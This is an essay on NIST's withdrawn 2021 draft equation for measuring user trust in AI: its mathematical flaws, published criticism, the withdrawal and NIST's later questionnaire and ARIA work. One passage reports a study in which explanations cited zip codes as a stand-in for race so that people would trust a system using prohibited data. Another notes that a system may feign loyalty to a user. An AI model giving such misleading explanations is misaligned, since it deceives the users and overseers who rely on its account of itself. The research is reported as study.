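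Dividing by risk also limits trust. No measured value can exceed 100%, and the pertinence weights add up to 1, so PTT can never be more than 1 ÷ *r*. UX and UTP cannot exceed 1 either, so the same limit applies to T. At a risk of 10, a flawless system with a perfect interface and the most trusting possible user scores 0.1. A music system that scored only 20% on every characteristic would have the same PTT at a risk of 2.

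If T is the likelihood that someone will trust a system, this cannot be right, because it would mean that doctors almost never trust even perfect equipment. The ceiling also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If the scale ran from 1 to 5 and the doctor chose 5, the limit would be 0.2. Dividing by the rating assumes that a risk of 10 is exactly five times a risk of 2, which the person giving the rating may not mean. The draft leaves open how to rate risk, but its formula already depends on the answer.

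The equation works better for comparing systems in a single setting. If the same doctor rates two diagnostic systems at the same risk, the division lowers both scores by the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged. People can also reasonably be expected to demand more of a system when more is at stake.

But dividing by risk is a poor way to represent a higher demand. Suppose both systems improved from 90% to 99.9% accuracy. The doctor's PTT would rise by about 0.001 and the student's by about 0.010, roughly seven times as much. Yet the improvement matters more to the doctor, because it eliminates almost all the wrong diagnoses, while the student only skips fewer songs. A formula whose minimum standard rises with risk would fit the example better. Then 90% might be plenty for music but unacceptable for diagnosis, and closing the gap would matter a great deal to the doctor.

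Adding the nine characteristics together causes a different problem, because strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The medical system scores zero on accountability, which the doctor rated 10 out of 10. Raising that score to 100% would add only about 0.015 to her PTT, taking it from 0.074 to 0.089. That gain is noticeable on such a compressed scale, but even with the zero, the system reaches more than 80% of its highest possible score. Mayer and colleagues thought that a perceived lack of any one of ability, benevolence or integrity could undermine trust, though they allowed that some trust might survive a weakness. A doctor who must answer for a diagnosis might well refuse a system for which nobody else is accountable, however secure it is.

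User experience multiplies the whole sum, so a UX score of zero reduces trust to zero, while a safety score of zero removes only one of nine contributions. Stanton's fingerprint research strongly supports the idea that bad instructions can make a sound device fail, but it doesn't justify treating a bad interface as enough to eliminate trust while letting other qualities offset a complete lack of safety.

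Stanton and Jensen drew on a model by Mayer and colleagues, which kept trust separate from perceived risk and proposed that a person acts when trust is greater than the risk. On that view, the doctor may trust the diagnostic system a great deal and still decline to rely on it because a mistake could kill the patient. Stanton and Jensen accepted this distinction but made risk part of how trustworthy the system seems. Their equation would therefore record the doctor's caution as a low opinion of the system. A developer who read the score that way might try to improve the system, when the doctor already thought it was good and wanted a second opinion or some other protection against its mistakes.

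The draft argues that a system's real qualities influence trust only as far as the user perceives them, but its formula uses a technical measurement, *m*, without adjusting it for the user's perception. The user's judgment enters through the pertinence ratings and the perceived risk, but nothing allows for a doctor who has never seen the accuracy figure, does not believe it, or has just watched the system make an obvious mistake. To be consistent with the draft's argument, the formula would have to replace the measured accuracy with the accuracy the doctor believes the system has. Researchers could then compare her belief with the measurement to see whether she had good reason to trust the system.

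## Criticism, withdrawal and NIST's later work on trust

Most of the criticism published in 2021 was about what the model left out, such as the companies behind AI systems and the danger of trusting a system too much, rather than the draft's arithmetic. One exception was Biometric Update's *NIST kicks off public discussion about creating trust in AI*, which called the draft dense and doubted that mathematics suited something that seemed "as unweighable as love". Stanton and Jensen could reply that they had offered the equation as an illustration, but the objections about omissions are harder to answer.

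### Whether a system deserves trust

Os Keyes, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, made the broadest attack in *Standard Evasions*, published in Real Life. Keyes complained that NIST was modeling whether people trust AI without asking whether the AI is worth trusting. The model treats distrust as a matter of users' perceptions, so a developer has a reason to change the algorithm only if the change will alter those perceptions. Keyes thought this mattered because NIST's guidance often becomes the rule in practice, as its secure hash algorithms did for web browsing. A company could then use the regulators' own standard to advertise how much people trusted its product, without anyone counting the people the product harmed.

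The best reply is in the draft's summary, where Stanton and Jensen wrote that their paper was "meant to complement" the work on the trustworthiness of AI systems. Other groups at NIST were doing that work, while Stanton was studying how users perceive the results. This answers the charge that NIST had ignored trustworthiness, but not the worry about how companies would use a trust score, because the draft did not require them to publish an assessment of the system alongside the score.

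Keyes also objected that the model contains only one user and one system. Amazon's voice assistant Alexa plays music and makes shopping lists, but it also collects data for Amazon. When Cami Rincón, Corinne Cath-Speth and Keyes interviewed trans people about voice assistants, the participants were less concerned with whether Siri could answer a question than with what Apple and Amazon wanted. They expected the software to work, which was part of the problem because software that works well is also good at collecting data.

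Stanton and Jensen cited a useful distinction for such cases but did not build it into the equation. The legal scholars Hill and O'Hara distinguish trust *that* a party will do something from trust *in* the party. Regulation can produce the first without the second. Keyes's interviewees trusted that Siri would answer them but did not trust Apple. The equation could account for part of this through a user's concern for privacy, but it has no term for the company's motives.

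Some people have no choice about using a system, such as employees whose work is tracked by software that can get them fired. Keyes wrote that such users may be trapped rather than trusting. The draft's abstract is open to this objection, because it treats people's reliance on voice assistants as evidence that they find them trustworthy to some degree. The equation is less open to it, because it could give a very low score to an employee who uses the tracking software every day, and the gap between the score and the use would be informative.

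Keyes was less fair to the draft's two examples. The essay summed up the doctor as a middle-aged woman who does not use computers, and suggested that, under the model, she might lack the attributes needed for trust. Stanton and Jensen gave her low technical competence but a lot of experience with AI, and never converted her age or sex into a number. Her score is lower because of the risk rating. But Keyes was right that the draft does not discuss how the harms of AI fall more heavily on some groups. VentureBeat's *NIST's proposal to evaluate trust in AI models faces significant challenges* (2021) raised the same problem, citing biased but seemingly trustworthy algorithms in hiring, lending and criminal justice.

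### The patient behind the doctor

The Future of Life Institute (2021), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, submitted a narrower and more practical formal comment. It first asked for definitions of the nine characteristics. The draft's table of contents lists a table of definitions, but the table is missing from the document. The institute pointed out that NIST had already defined many of the terms elsewhere.

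Omitting the definitions affects the scores as well as the wording. The doctor and the student both rate accuracy, reliability and resiliency at 9. Together these make up 42% of the doctor's total weighting and 61% of the student's. If a user takes the three words to mean roughly the same thing, the equation counts one quality three times. Stanton and Jensen did not address this in the draft, although a revision could easily have supplied the definitions.

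The institute's second point was that a doctor uses a diagnostic system on behalf of someone else. It proposed that User Trust Potential, the term for what a person brings to any AI system, should take account of both doctor and patient, because some patients trust their doctors less than others do. That would combine two people's attitudes in one number and mix trust in a doctor with trust in a machine. A separate score for the patient would be clearer. The draft allows for one in principle, since its abstract describes the user as "the human affected by the AI", which fits the patient better than the doctor. But the patient may never see the system's screen or its accuracy figures. The patient's trust would then depend mostly on the doctor, and the equation has no term for that.

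The institute also wanted NIST to add "loyalty", meaning how far a system serves a given person's goals and interests. A diagnostic system loyal to the hospital might keep down the cost of care, and one loyal to the doctor might reduce the doctor's liability. The institute argued that the system should be loyal to the patient, much as a human doctor has a duty to be. It suggested making loyalty a tenth characteristic or adding it to an existing one, such as accountability.

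Loyalty is the most useful of the proposed changes because it names what Keyes's interviewees doubted. It would also have given the equation a counterpart to benevolence, but adding it to the sum would not have been enough, because high scores on the other characteristics could offset disloyalty. The institute also warned that a system may present itself as loyal to a person while putting others first. Asking users how loyal a system seems would not detect this.

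### Trusting a system too much

Himabindu Lakkaraju, a computer scientist at Harvard, said in 2021 that she was happy NIST was trying to quantify trust, but warned that explanations can produce unusually high trust when it is not warranted. She and her colleagues had given doctors the records of about 2,000 patients, along with an AI system's predictions, and asked them which patients would have a stroke within six months. The doctors predicted best when they had the most information about the system, including its accuracy and confidence. They did worse when they had an explanation of the system without those figures. This suggests the explanation made them trust the system too much, although they could also have done worse because the explanation was confusing.

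VentureBeat reported on an earlier experiment, from 2019, in which Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani built a system designed to mislead people. An explanation of an algorithm that uses race can mention only zip codes, because zip codes are closely enough related to race to reproduce the algorithm's decisions. They found that such explanations could persuade people to trust a system that used prohibited information.

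Calibrated trust, which matches a system's real reliability, is hard to achieve. If a diagnostic system is right 90% of the time, a doctor who believes it is right 99% of the time will check too few of its diagnoses, and one who believes it is right 60% of the time will reject a lot of good advice. Even a doctor who knows the correct figure may not know which diagnoses to doubt. Confidence scores may not solve this problem, although they should help. A team at IBM Research tested them by showing people an AI system's predictions of other people's incomes. Adding the scores increased trust but did not improve decisions, possibly because the participants did not know enough to correct the system's errors.

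Stanton and Jensen listed a 2019 guide to evaluating calibrated trust in their works cited but never referred to it in the text. In their equation, a better explainability score always raises trust. Lakkaraju's findings suggest that this may accurately predict what people do. The danger is that a developer will read the higher score as an improvement. Stanton's best answer to her is his request for experiments to validate the model, because they could show whether people's trust rises only when it should.

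Masooda Bashir of the University of Illinois, who studies trust in autonomous vehicles, also called the proposal a positive development. She wanted the user's score to reflect mood and to change as people learn how a system performs. In a 2016 study, she and her co-authors found that stress can influence attitudes about trusting AI.

The draft already contained much of what Bashir asked for, partly because Stanton and Jensen had drawn on a review she wrote with Kevin Hoff. Hoff and Bashir divided the causes of trust in automation into the user's disposition, the situation (including workload) and what the user learns from the system's performance. Stanton and Jensen described all three but left learning out of their equation for trust. They also cited research suggesting that people expect machines to be flawless, so a machine's error damages trust more than a human helper's does, and that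 people forgive humanlike machines more readily. A doctor who sees a bad mistake on her first day with a system may therefore trust it much less than a colleague who sees the same mistake after a year, even though the system is equally accurate for both.

Later researchers have measured how trust changes over time. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a testbed for studying trust calibration while someone uses a chatbot. Participants first answer questions about their general trust in AI, their aversion to risk and how much various trust factors matter to them. They then rate the chatbot as they use it, and the software records each rating alongside the system's state so that researchers can see how people respond to a particular event. Afterwards, participants rate how well the chatbot did on the trust factors. The questions about disposition and importance resemble the inputs Stanton and Jensen proposed,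 but their equation had no way to check a person's trust against what the system was doing at the time.

### The withdrawal and the AI Risk Management Framework

NIST had said on its *AI User Trust* project page that the authors would review and adjudicate every comment before publishing a final version. Instead, NIST withdrew the draft on January 4, 2023, "effective immediately". The notice gives no reason and lists no replacement publication, although its standard wording allows for one.

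On January 26, NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to managing risk for organizations that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems. Congress had directed NIST to write it, and the agency had worked on it with companies and public bodies for 18 months. The withdrawal notice does not mention the framework, and the close timing does not show that one event caused the other.

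The framework has seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, which correspond closely to the draft's nine.

| Draft of 2021 | Framework of 2023 |
|---|---|
| Accuracy; reliability | Valid and reliable |
| Safety | Safe |
| Security; resiliency | Secure and resilient |
| Accountability | Accountable and transparent |
| Explainability | Explainable and interpretable |
| Privacy | Privacy-enhanced |
| Objectivity | Fair, with harmful bias managed |

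The change from objectivity to fairness partly addresses Keyes's complaint about unequal effects. An employer may be satisfied with a hiring system that treats some applicants unfairly, but the framework counts the unfairness as a defect whether or not the employer notices it. The framework also adds transparency, but it still does not include loyalty as a separate characteristic. It does not combine its characteristics into a score of how much anyone trusts a system, so it does not answer Stanton's original question about measuring user trust.

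### Testing questionnaires instead of an equation

NIST kept working on that question, and it describes the project behind the draft as "foundational work" for its later research on measuring user trust. That research started with questionnaires psychologists had developed for trust in automation and tested whether they also worked for AI.

The researchers ran an online study of federal employees and members of the public. Participants imagined using AI systems in various situations and reported how much they would trust them. NIST's *Questionnaire Exploring Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence*, the plan for the public part, set a target of 1,200 adults recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The plan used two questionnaires, the Jian scale and the Malle scale. The Malle scale covers both competence and moral qualities such as sincerity,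 so it is closer to benevolence than any of the draft's nine characteristics.

Each questionnaire had three versions. One described the imagined systems without mentioning their accuracy, another described them as 75% accurate, and the third as 99% accurate. The researchers planned to assign 200 people at random to each of the six combinations. This design can test the draft's assumption that telling people about a system's accuracy changes their trust in it.

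NIST's *Human-Centered SI*, a summary of the agency's research, reports that in both groups the scores were mostly related to the causes and effects of trust as theory predicts. The team presented the work at the Human-Computer Interaction International conference in 2025. The result supports using the questionnaires for AI, but it does not test the draft's equation, and people who imagine a system do not experience its failures. In its plan, NIST also ruled out generalizing beyond the participants and people like them.

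Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures*, tested the Jian scale and a newer questionnaire in an online experiment with 1,485 people. They found that the Jian scale measures trust and distrust separately. If a researcher averages all the answers, a person with strong reasons both to trust and to distrust a system may therefore get the same middling score as a person with no opinion. The single trust score in the 2021 equation has the same limitation.

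In 2022 NIST researchers also interviewed 25 members of the public and 20 AI experts working in American industry about AI. Participants often compared AI with human beings, and when they discussed ethics they tended to see AI as something that people make and use. This supports Keyes and the Future of Life Institute, because it suggests that people judging an AI system also think about who makes and uses it.

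### Field tests with real users

NIST used the questionnaire study to help write questions for a program that tested working AI applications with people. It launched the program, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), in spring 2024 to find out whether AI systems are, among other things, reliable, safe and fair in real use, according to NIST's *AI Evaluations* (2024). Earlier NIST evaluations had concentrated on accuracy, bias or particular technical abilities, as GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* explained.

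ARIA has three levels of testing. Model testing checks whether an application can do what its developer claims. In red teaming, testers try to make it misbehave. In field testing, people use it as they ordinarily would. Five organizations submitted seven applications for the pilot (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). Its three scenarios were TV Spoilers, Meal Planner and Pathfinder. Annotators assessed the recorded conversations, and the testers filled in questionnaires about their experience.

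NIST combined the results in what it calls measurement trees, which build a summary from many smaller measurements. JD Supra's *NIST Releases Overview of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* lists ten dimensions for the overall measure, including the framework's seven characteristics. In its report on the pilot, NIST (2025) said that the annotators' judgments and the testers' perceptions served as indicators of a system's broader characteristics.

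Because the pilot kept testers' opinions separate from annotators' findings, it is a better basis for studying calibrated trust than the 2021 equation, which multiplied measured values and users' opinions together. If testers liked a meal planner but annotators found that its advice was bad, researchers could see the disagreement. But the pilot covered only seven applications in three scenarios, too few to show how well people judge AI systems in general. It mainly showed that NIST could collect both kinds of evidence in one evaluation.

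### The program in late 2026

An executive order of September 29, 2026, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", led NIST to replace "AI" with "SI" in its communications, except in references to completed work and historical documents. Its human-centered AI program is now called Human-Centered Super Intelligence. The new name does not mean that the program studies a different kind of system. Its current projects include research on how employees use generative AI at work.

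As of October 28, NIST listed ARIA and the research on measuring user trust as work completed before the order, though it said more results from the trust study were still to come. It published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations on September 18. It also drafted the TEVV-Athlon Framework, a four-stage method for organizations that want to design their own tests of AI systems, and took public comments on it until October 6.

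Jensen, who was at the University of Connecticut when he and Stanton wrote the draft, later joined NIST and continued this research. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* lists him among the program's leads, and he co-wrote both the pilot report and the planning manual. Stanton is not an author of either, or of the two AI papers that appear with the withdrawn draft in NIST's list of Jensen's publications. Mary Theofanos, who led the fingerprint studies, co-wrote both AI papers. NIST's descriptions of the questionnaire study do not name the researchers. None of these records shows Stanton taking part in the later work, but author lists can leave out people who advised or helped.
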